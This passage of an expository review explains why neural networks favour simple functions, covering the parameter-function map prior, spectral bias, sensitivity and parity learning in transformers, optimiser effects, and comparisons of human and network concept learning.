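*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the bias matters by changing its strength. Earlier studies had found a bias and good predictions in the same networks but could not vary the bias much, so some other property might have been responsible for the predictions. The 2025 study again used seven inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, with a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. Its units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With these units, the bias weakens as the spread of the starting weights (the standard deviation of their Gaussian) increases. The researchers varied the spread from 1 to 8 and drew 10⁸ sets of weights to estimate the probabilities.

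At a spread of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so the bias almost exactly offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions would turn up about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws, and the network was exponentially more likely to produce complex functions than simple ones.

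This partly answers the objection, which describes the network with a spread of 8 but does not apply to the one with a spread of 1. But a flat P(K) means only that simple functions are about as likely as complex ones. The bias looks large because it is measured against picking functions at random, which almost never gives a simple one.

The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 objects until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fit such a training set perfectly. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starts for each target function. When the target was simple, the network with the weaker bias made far more mistakes on the unseen objects. It usually ended at functions more complex than the target, while the other network's most common result was usually simpler. When the target was very complex, both did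 badly. A hypothetical learner that picks at random among the functions that fit did no better than guessing on any target.

The training examples help explain the difference. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all objects gets *m* random examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on a quarter of them, it gets 64 examples right about once in 10⁸ cases. This rules out nearly all the wrong functions when they start with a modest share of the probability. But if complex functions start with almost all of it, enough wrong ones fit the examples that together they are more probable than the right one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues multiplied P(K) by an estimate of the probability of fitting the examples at each level of complexity. For both networks, the result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found.

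They also discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity hardly changed the number of mistakes for the network with the stronger bias, but mistakes rose steadily with the limit for the learner without a bias. The strong bias therefore prevents many of the mistakes that a ban on complex functions would prevent.

The pattern was similar with images. The researchers trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. A larger spread of starting weights, which makes random functions more complex, led to more mistakes on new images. Replacing some of the digits' labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and narrowed the gap between the networks, as it had with the Boolean functions. These systems are too large for the probability calculation,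 so the evidence here is that the results resemble those for Boolean functions.

The experiment is strong evidence that the bias matters for generalisation (how well a network does on unseen inputs), but weaker evidence about which kind of simplicity matters. A large spread pushes tanh networks into what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This makes functions harder to compress and also makes their answers change more often when one property changes. Either effect could explain the extra mistakes.

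### Whether training follows the prior

Nobody trains a large network by drawing weights until some of them fit. For P(f) to predict what networks learn, gradient descent has to arrive at functions in roughly the same proportions. Imagine training by random draws anyway, throwing away every draw that gets a training example wrong. The draws that remain give f with the probability

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits the training set S, and 0 otherwise

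where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule. The examples rule functions out but leave the ratios between the others unchanged, so if one function had 1,000 times the prior probability of another and both fit, it is still 1,000 times as likely.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared P_B with the probability that actual training ends at f. They trained between 10⁴ and 10⁶ copies of a network from different starting weights, stopped each one when it classified the whole training set correctly, and counted how often each function appeared, where a function is the list of answers to a fixed set of test inputs. They calculated P_B with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

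The two probabilities agreed closely across several network designs, several variants of SGD, and data sets that included handwritten digits, clothing and film reviews. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found the few functions with high P_B, and these tended to be simple and accurate. The researchers conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of the bias. The choice of SGD variant and settings such as the batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

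Valle Pérez and colleagues had found a similar agreement with their Boolean network. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training set, so they used two variants, one of which more often picks examples that the network has been getting wrong. The agreement was close when they assumed widely spread weights in their calculation and significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread. When they trained networks on images, the weights had about a tenth of the variance they had been assuming. With that smaller variance, the theory guaranteed much lower accuracy than the networks achieved. They suggest that SGD might add a helpful bias of its own.

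Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the argument in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* depends on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not directly apply to real networks. Some evidence counts against this objection. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a network of ordinary width with the Gaussian process on ten images, the frequencies of the different labellings matched very well. In the 2025 study, the infinite-width calculation also agreed closely with the results of training the small Boolean network. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, and Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled finite networks directly, in a 2020 study that Mingard and colleagues cite.

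The direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training set, then measure its accuracy on new inputs. Pakman and colleagues describe two recent attempts with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran this test and found that their networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD, but the method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger data sets and a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how much of parameter space gives each level of accuracy on new data. In many of their models, most of the space that fitted the training data generalised at least as well as networks trained with SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

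Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images. Their program moves through parameter space by flipping a few weights at a time, rather than drawing settings at random until one fits the training images. As it goes, it estimates how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and it favours combinations that seem rare so that it visits them all about equally often. The final estimates show which test accuracy is most common among the settings that fit every training image. Across three network designs and two image datasets, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

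The most plausible account so far seems to be that the path gradient descent takes matters when there is little data, but the parameter-function map dominates when there is more. However, 600 images is still a small training set, and networks in practical use don't have two-valued weights. The experiment also measured accuracy, which is evidence about simplicity only if the true rule is simple.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the 2025 study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. They give SGD a role in the second, where batch size can change accuracy by up to 5 per cent. On the first, they point to infinitely wide models, which do nearly as well as trained networks without using SGD. But a network's internal features change less during training as it gets wider,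 and in the infinite-width limit they don't change at all. The match between the two probabilities is therefore evidence about which function a network ends up with, though it doesn't show which features a real network forms during training.

### Tables with few yeses or few noes

Part of the bias has little to do with patterns. A table is also simple if nearly all its answers are the same, wherever the exceptions fall. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) measures this with entropy. If a fraction *p* of the answers are "yes", the entropy is

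H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when half of them are "yes". In a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, individual functions with low entropy are more probable on average than those with high entropy. Adding a bias term, a constant that shifts the total before the threshold, strengthens the effect considerably. For infinitely wide networks, the paper proves that the effect also grows with the number of ReLU layers.

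Part of the reason is that there are far fewer lopsided tables than balanced ones. Of the tables with 128 answers, 128 have a single "yes", but about 2.4 × 10³⁷ have exactly 64. If a random network produced one "yes" about as often as it produced 64, each table with a single "yes" would be about 10³⁵ times as probable as the average table with 64. This part of the bias only requires random networks to give lopsided answers fairly often, which can happen whenever the final total tends to fall on one side of the threshold. Most people wouldn't call "yes for this one object and no for all others" a pattern, although the description is short.

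Entropy doesn't fully explain the bias, however. A string such as 01010101 has the highest possible entropy but a low Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had an entropy of exactly 1, so none was more lopsided than another. The networks still made fewer mistakes on targets with lower Lempel-Ziv scores, and on targets whose answers changed less often between similar objects. The bias therefore extends to how the answers are arranged, but this test doesn't show whether it is towards short descriptions or towards answers that stay the same between similar objects.

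### Changing the bias

The size and direction of the bias depend on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many network designs and evaluated the resulting functions on a grid of points. They scored each function on how rapidly its output varies, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well its values compress. The three scores were mostly correlated.

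Networks with ReLUs almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions (the fixed function that each unit applies to its total), complexity rose sharply as the weights grew or layers were added. The difference arises because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so doubling all the weights and constants in a layer makes the function taller but keeps its shape. A tanh unit levels off, so larger weights turn its gentle slope into an abrupt step, and several layers of such steps can produce a very jagged function.

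Layer normalisation, which rescales the totals in each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights on complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept functions simple at any depth. Multiplying internal quantities together, as the attention layers of language models do, made functions more complex. The number of units in a layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues built a network out of sine waves that had no preference for slow variation over fast. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network was practically useless.

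They conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Most networks in use have one because researchers settled on components that produce it. This limits how far the results for ReLU networks generalise. It also supports the claim that the bias comes from the parameter-function map, because the differences between networks appear before any training. Complexity before training also correlated strongly with complexity afterwards.

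If the bias depends on the activation function, it should be possible to choose an activation function that suits the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for one automatically in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They represented an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the network's accuracy on data held back from training. They then measured complexity by how much the network's output goes up and down along straight paths between training examples.

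The search improved image classification very little. When it started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant close to one already in wide use. But when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, ReLUs did worse than the learned activation functions, even though the images and the information to learn were the same. The learned activation functions were more irregular and led to more complex functions. On 16 sets of tabular data, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. On some arithmetic tasks, networks with standard activation functions memorise the examples long before they generalise, and learned activation functions could eliminate this delay.

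So the same pictures can require a simpler or a more complex function, depending on how the task codes the answer. Activation functions also affect more than complexity. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLUs and with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. In tasks where several image features predicted the label equally well during training, different learned activation functions could lead the network to use different features.

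## Networks learn slowly varying functions first

The bias described so far exists before training, because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Training adds another bias, because gradient descent usually fits the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias, after the spectrum of frequencies in a function. A low-frequency function changes gradually as the input changes, while a high-frequency function goes up and down many times over the same range.

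### Why some errors shrink faster

Take a network with a single number as its output, and suppose training reduces ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the squared error over the examples. Correcting the output for one example changes the weights, which changes the output for other examples too. The size of this side effect is given by the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for *x* rises as each weight increases. The kernel is large when the same weights matter for both inputs, as they usually do when the inputs are similar.

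Suppose a network is trained on two very similar examples, with a kernel of 1 between each example and itself and 0.98 between the two. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting each one also helps the other, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.98 = 1.98. If one output is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the rate is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. The error that is the same for both neighbouring inputs, which varies slowly, therefore shrinks much faster than the one that changes sign between them, which varies rapidly.

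Larger training sets work the same way. We can split the errors into patterns, the eigenvectors of K, so that each pattern shrinks without disturbing the others. If the kernel stays fixed and the steps are small, a pattern of size *a* follows

a(t) = a(0) e^(−ηλt)

where *t* is training time, η is the learning rate (γ in the earlier formula), and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, which is smaller for patterns with higher frequencies. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias in these terms, as faster decay of the low-frequency components.

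With a learning rate of 0.505, the two-example case gives ηλ ≈ 1 for the shared error, which varies slowly, and ηλ ≈ 0.01 for the alternating error, which varies rapidly. At t = 5, the shared error has shrunk to e⁻⁵, less than 1 per cent of its starting size. The alternating error is still at e^(−0.05), about 95 per cent, and takes until t = 500 to shrink as far.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that the time to learn a component of frequency *k* grows as *k*². Frequency 10 therefore takes 100 times as long as frequency 1. If low frequencies alone can fit the training data, the error disappears before the network learns much else, so the order of learning also affects which function the network ends up with. The paper also finds an exception, because without bias terms these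 networks cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, including some simple, slowly varying ones.

### Sums of sine waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so that high frequencies accounted for most of the error.

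The researchers moved the trained weights a small distance in random directions, and the high-frequency parts of the function deteriorated much more than the low-frequency parts. They infer that weights must be finely tuned to one another to express high frequencies, so such weights occupy little of the parameter space. This suggests that the order of learning and the prior probability P(f) partly reflect the same property of the network.

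The effect also appeared with images. Rahaman and colleagues trained the network to distinguish two handwritten digits, but added a wave to the target answers. When the wave had a low frequency, the network learned it along with the digits and did worse on the true answers. When the wave had a high frequency, the network at first learned the digits but not the wave, so its error on the true answers fell. The error later rose again.

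What counts as a high frequency depends on how the data are arranged. If the inputs lie along a winding curve, a function can vary quickly along the curve but slowly across the space around it. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies along such a curve became easier to learn as the curve became more complex.

### Where the fixed kernel fails

The exponential formula assumes that the kernel never changes. This holds in the limit of infinite width, where a network's internal features stay fixed during training. In a network of ordinary size, changing the weights also changes ∇f, and therefore the kernel.

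A network with only two weights shows what difference this makes. Let its output be *abx* and the target *sx*, and start with *a* and *b* equal and close to zero. If we write *u* for the product *ab* and set the learning rate to 1, gradient descent on ½(s − ab)² gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The rate now depends on how much the network has learned. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off, whereas with a fixed kernel it is fastest at the start. If *u* starts at 0.001, a component with *s* = 1 gets halfway to its target at about t = 3.5. A weaker component with *s* = 0.5 has reached only 6 per cent of its target by then, and gets halfway at about t = 6.2.

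*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the same behaviour in two-layer networks without activation functions. From small starting weights, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first. Before it learns each one, the loss stays almost flat near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. A component's strength is how closely it links the inputs to the answers in the training data, so this order need not match the order of frequencies.

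Spectral bias doesn't require a fixed kernel. Rahaman and colleagues explain it partly by the size of the weights, which limits how steep the function can be and grows only gradually during training. In their experiment, the weights in each layer grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. But the bias depends on the network's design, since the sine-wave network that Teney and colleagues built had no preference for slowly varying functions.

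### Sensitivity

Yes-or-no properties have no frequencies in the ordinary sense, but we can still ask how often the answer changes between similar objects. The sensitivity of a rule at an object is the number of single-property changes that would change the answer. Averaging over all 2ⁿ objects gives the average sensitivity:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ #{ i : f(x) ≠ f(x with property i changed) }

With three properties, a rule that always gives the same answer has an average sensitivity of 0. For "red", exactly one of the three possible changes alters the answer for every object, so the average is 1. For "at least two of the three", no single change matters for the object with all three properties or the one with none. Each of the other six objects has two changes that matter, so the average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. For parity, every change matters, so the average is 3.

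The next table compares average sensitivity with the formula lengths from the section on human learning. No agreed scale measures how easy a rule is to state in English, so the table gives a phrase for each rule.

| Rule | Phrase in English | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest with exclusive or added | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, large and round | Those with all three | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
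| Type I | The red ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type III | The large ones among the round, the red ones among the rest | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Type IV | Those with at least two of the three | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Type II | Those that are both red and large, or neither | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Type V | The red ones, but reversed for large round objects | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Type VI (parity) | Those with an odd number of the three | 10 | 3 | 3 |

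Formula length and sensitivity rank even some simple concepts differently. "Red, large and round" needs a longer formula than "red" but is less sensitive, because the answer is "no" for nearly every object. Type II's formula is as short as Type III's, or shorter if "exclusive or" is allowed, but Type II is more sensitive. The rankings differ most on parity, which has the highest sensitivity but can be described in a short English phrase. Apart from ties, average sensitivity puts the six types in the order that Pape and colleagues report for people who cannot easily separate the properties.

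The differences grow with the number of properties. With 21 properties, a rule that depends on only one property still has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority, the rule whose answer is "yes" when more than half of the properties are present, has a sensitivity of 3.7, and parity has 21. A rule with random answers has about 10.5, since changing a property reverses the answer half the time.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) use a standard identity that connects sensitivity to frequency. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1 like the properties, every Boolean rule is a weighted sum of parities over different subsets of the properties, much as a sound is a sum of sine waves. Majority on three properties, for instance, is

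½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

The average sensitivity is the sum, over all parities, of the squared weight times the number of properties in the parity. For majority, that is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, as before. A parity over many properties corresponds to a high-frequency wave, and Hahn and Rofin describe a bias towards low sensitivity as an analogue of spectral bias.

Suppose the fixed kernel is 1 for identical objects and halves with each property in which two objects differ. Its error patterns are the parities. With three properties, the eigenvalues are 1.125 for a single property, 0.375 for a parity over two and 0.125 for a parity over all three. Each property added to a parity makes it three times slower to learn, so with 20 properties the full parity takes over a billion times as long as a single property. The kernels of actual networks have other values, but this example shows how quickly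 the delay can grow.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Gradient descent has the same difficulty with parity as people who learn it from examples. Gradient descent usually works by improving a partly right solution, but with parity, knowing only some of the properties gives no information about the answer.

The same fact limits the gradient. Each entry of the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with a quantity computed from the network. Suppose the target is one of M possible parities. Different parities are uncorrelated over all inputs, so the squared correlations of any fixed quantity with the M parities add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/M. When M is large, the gradient at the start is therefore almost the same whichever parity is the target.

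There are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², possible parities of 40-bit strings. A typical correlation is at most about one in a million, and detecting it takes about 10¹² examples. If the learner knows that only four of the 40 bits count, there are 91,390 possibilities. The typical correlation can then be as large as 0.003, which can be detected with around 100,000 examples. Paren traces this argument to Kearns's 1998 work on algorithms that learn only from averages over examples, such as these correlations. Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit because it works with the individual examples.

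This argument covers parities over an unknown subset of the bits. Abbe and colleagues found that whether a network learns the parity of all the bits can depend on its starting weights.

The difficulty also depends on the inputs. If each of three properties is present only 10 per cent of the time, a red object usually has no other property. Its number of properties is therefore odd 82 per cent of the time, while the number for an object that isn't red is even 82 per cent of the time. Colour alone gives the right answer for 82 per cent of objects, which provides gradient descent with a signal to learn from. In work by Daniely and Malach (2020), networks learned parities from uneven inputs of this general kind.

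Splitting the task into steps also helps. Hahn and Rofin trained a network to give the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays small however long the string is. People do much the same when they count the ones in a string.

### Low sensitivity in transformers

Much of the research on sensitivity concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. When the random weights were drawn from a wide range, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. When the starting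 weights were set as they usually are in practice, both types had low sensitivity, though transformers' was somewhat lower.

The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings until they made no mistakes. Many functions fit such a training set, and the transformers consistently learned less sensitive ones than the other networks did.

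LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled with it. When the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, transformers learned the rule, but LSTMs memorised the training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. The full parity suits an LSTM, which needs to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Which parity is simpler for a network therefore depends on its architecture, although the four-bit parity has lower average sensitivity and is simpler by that measure.

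Bhattamishra and colleagues report two results that go against their hypothesis. On strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on similar tasks. On film reviews and other text labelled as positive or negative, trained transformers did not consistently have lower sensitivity than LSTMs. They also say that the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain why transformers learn the four-bit parity.

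Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation of the bias. A transformer moves information between positions by attention, which takes weighted averages over the whole string. Changing one bit in a string of *n* bits typically moves such an average by only about 1/*n*, but it always reverses the correct answer for parity. Layer normalisation can magnify the small change by dividing a layer's values by their spread, if that spread is tiny. But the spread stays tiny only if the weights are set very precisely.

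They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the string, tiny changes to its weights cause large errors on long enough strings. In their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the length grew, while solutions for majority changed little. They also trained transformers on part of the table of random rules with ten properties. The networks filled in the rest, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original rules and had less fragile solutions. The proof covers which solutions are fragile on very long strings, so it doesn't show what route training takes.

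Vasudeva and colleagues extended the measure beyond Boolean functions in 2025. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity correlates with better robustness and with flatter minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss.

A rule can still be difficult for reasons that average sensitivity doesn't measure. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the strings for which changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. About two thirds of all 21-bit strings are like this for majority, but none are for "Is the first bit a one?", because changing the first bit always changes the answer. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has such strings once the inputs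 are long enough. Almost every setting of the weights therefore fails on the first-bit rule at some length, at least if the network has to answer with a fixed margin of confidence.

This is one of the simplest rules a person could state, and its average sensitivity is only 1. The failure may not matter in practice, since the same researchers found that transformers learned the rule reliably at moderate lengths. The transformers also learned majority reliably, but did not reach the correct pattern of sensitivities for parity.

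### Noise and complex features

Noise in the training data can make a bias towards low sensitivity helpful or harmful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with some randomly flipped bits, but with labels computed from the original strings. Transformers recovered the correct rule for some parities and majorities over a few bits, and did so far more often than LSTMs. Transformers typically failed to recover random rules over a few bits, even when they predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible.

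For example, suppose the rule is "red, large and round", and each recorded property is wrong a quarter of the time. If all eight kinds of object are equally common, an object recorded with all three properties really has them with probability 0.75³, or 42 per cent. The best guess is therefore always "no", a simpler rule than the true one. If the rule is parity instead, the best guess is the parity of the recorded properties, which is right 56 per cent of the time. Peters and colleagues find that the best rule for noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the true rule and often less sensitive. They attribute the transformers' failures to this difference combined with the transformers' bias.

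Paren put the noise in the labels instead, and compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. The experiments varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the correct answer, and its availability, which is how easily a given network can extract and use it. A larger *d* made Paren's parities, which were computed from half of the *d* bits, less available, and wrong labels made them less predictive.

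Wrong labels affected transformers less than MLPs, which often memorised them. But MLPs kept improving on complex features as they got more data. They reliably learned parities up to *d* = 16 with 8,000 examples, and up to *d* = 22 with 80,000. The transformers also learned *d* = 16 with 8,000 examples, but more data made them worse when the number of training steps was fixed. At *d* = 18 with 80,000 examples, they got only 51 per cent of the training examples right. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformers learned this parity perfectly, so they had failed earlier because they learned too slowly.

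In another experiment, five small parities each agreed with the answer 60 per cent of the time, and one larger parity always agreed with it. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they mostly failed to use the larger parity once it had ten or more bits. With fresh examples at every step, the MLPs did better, while the transformers often did worse.

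The comparison is limited because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and were trained with different learning rates and safeguards against memorising. Paren also used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, because plain SGD performs poorly on parity.

One of Paren's results also shows a limit of average sensitivity. Both kinds of network learned a parity over eight of 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, and then classified new strings correctly. The parity has an average sensitivity of 8, but a table that memorised the examples and gave random answers elsewhere would have about the same, so sensitivity cannot explain why the networks found the parity. The parity does have a much shorter description than the table.

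### Complexity grows during training

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity throughout training and found that it rose gradually in both transformers and LSTMs. It also rose gradually on the text data, where the two architectures didn't differ consistently at the end of training. Paren also cites a 2019 result by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks trained with SGD learned functions of increasing complexity. The networks first learned a roughly linear function and retained it even after training converged.

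The increase isn't always gradual. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly to zero, and at the same moment the solution became much more fragile. According to Barak and colleagues (2022), such jumps happen because the signal from the relevant bits grows slowly while the loss hardly changes, and the loss falls abruptly once the signal is strong enough.

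Networks also don't always go from simple functions to complex ones. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on division modulo 97, a task on which they first memorise the examples and only later learn the general rule. The rule is much shorter than a list of memorised answers, so the network probably moves from a complex function to a simpler one, at least when complexity is measured by description length.

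### The choice of optimiser

Other training methods can change the order of learning. Muon, which developers have used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update to a matrix of weights so that every direction in the update has equal strength. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of Muon, all the components of the data grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish first because they have the least growing to do. This version avoids the long flat stretches of gradient descent, but also skips the stage when the network uses only one or two components.

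They tested the consequences on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. At first, the network trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon started using the pixel much earlier. At the end of training, the SGD network still relied more on the shape and the Muon network more on the pixel.

SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better. The position of a pixel is far easier to describe than the shape of a handwritten digit. Making the pixel brighter doesn't change that description, but it changed how much SGD relied on the pixel.

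In another task, seven input sources each encoded the same four numbers differently, and the network had to produce the right output through any of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD also gave correct outputs for the other pairings, because it had learned a representation shared by all the sources. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest. The tasks are small, but they show that changing the optimiser can change the function the same network learns from the same data.

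### A fine stripe and an irregular curve

Spectral bias can rank functions in the opposite order from how easily people can describe them. A pattern of 50 equal waves between 0 and 1 has a high frequency, but anyone can describe it as "50 even stripes", and two numbers (the frequency and the starting point) specify it once its height is given. The sum of five slower waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, each with its own height and starting point, is a smoother but irregular curve that takes ten numbers to specify. Rahaman and colleagues' network fitted frequencies up to 25 before it fitted 50, so by the same ordering it would learn the irregular curve before the stripes.

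This is a thought experiment, but it agrees with the results of Sablé-Meyer's group on shapes with short programs. It concerns patterns that people can see in full. Someone who saw only a few scattered points of the stripes might not find the pattern either, just as people struggle to find parity from examples.

Boolean rules show the same mismatch. Among all rules that compare a weighted sum of 21 properties with a threshold, majority has the highest average sensitivity, 3.7. A rule with 21 arbitrary weights therefore has an average sensitivity of at most 3.7, although a person would need all 21 weights to apply it exactly. Parity has an average sensitivity of 21, even though one sentence is enough to teach a person how to apply it.

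## People and networks tested on the same problems

The comparison of fine stripes with an irregular curve was a thought experiment, but a few research groups have run actual experiments. They gave people and networks the same small problems, or compared the problems that are hard for networks with those that a theory predicts are hard for people. Most of these studies use Boolean rules with three or four properties.

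### Learning effort and formula length

*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) covered all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules on four properties. The researchers trained 25 networks on each rule, more than 1.6 million in total, each with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. They measured learning effort as the average loss over 400 passes through the data, which is lower for a network that learns faster.

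The researchers compared this effort with formula length in many candidate languages of thought. They started from nine logical operators, including "and", "or", "not", "if" and "exclusive or", which can be combined into 512 sets. Of these, 468 can express every rule, and 358 remain when languages with identical formula lengths for every rule are counted as one. For each language, the researchers ranked the rules by the length of their shortest formula.

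The rank correlation between effort and length was positive in all 358 languages but ranged from 0.22 to 0.77, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring these values shows that the two rankings shared about 5 to 59 per cent of their variation.

Much of the difference arose because the correlation dropped sharply in languages with a parity operator, meaning "exclusive or" or its opposite, "both or neither". Writing the parity of all four properties takes four mentions of properties with "exclusive or", but 16 with just "and", "or" and "not". This rule therefore counts as simple in a language with "exclusive or", although networks learn it slowly. The same mismatch affects the many other rules that contain a parity. Languages with more operators also fitted somewhat better. Carcassi and Szymanik suspect this is because these languages produce fewer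 different formula lengths, and so more ties.

No people took part, so this compares networks with a theory of people. The experiments on Shepard's six types supply some of the missing human evidence. The classic human order of difficulty also fits formula length badly when "exclusive or" is a basic symbol, so in this respect a language without that basic symbol suits both people and networks better.

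The evidence is weaker than the number of rules suggests. Many of the 65,536 rules are identical except that they have their properties swapped, and 3,984 remain if we count such rules once. Average loss is also low for any rule whose answer is almost always "no", since a network can get most answers right without learning the exceptions.

### A constant answer comes first

The simplest function gives the same answer to every input, so its sensitivity is zero. It can still reduce the error if some answers are more common than others. Under squared error, the best constant answer is the average of the correct answers. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that people and networks both pass through this solution early in training.

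Participants spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets. The plants formed a hierarchy, so some went with many planets and others with few. Someone who ignored the planet and relied on overall frequencies would choose the common plants too often. People made this mistake at first, so their rate of correctly rejecting plants at the top of the hierarchy fell before it rose. A second group of participants showed the same pattern, as did convolutional networks, which are designed for images and were given handwritten digits in place of planets.

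The kernel from the previous section explains why networks do this. A bias term in the output layer shifts the output for every input by the same amount, so it adds a constant *c* to every entry of the kernel. With N examples, this adds *c*N to the eigenvalue of the pattern in which all errors are equal, but doesn't change the eigenvalue of any pattern whose errors sum to zero. The constant part of the error therefore shrinks faster than it would without the bias term, even if the bias starts at zero.

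Linear networks without bias terms did not show the early drop. Convolutional networks without bias terms did, because images of digits resemble one another. The effect disappeared when the researchers copied each class of digit into a separate part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. A tendency toward a constant answer can therefore come from the network or from the data.

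Rubruck and colleagues could not tell which of these causes applies to people, and compared only the general shape of the learning curves. Another possible cause, which the networks lack, is that people who have no idea yet deliberately choose the most common answer.

### One property, then the exceptions

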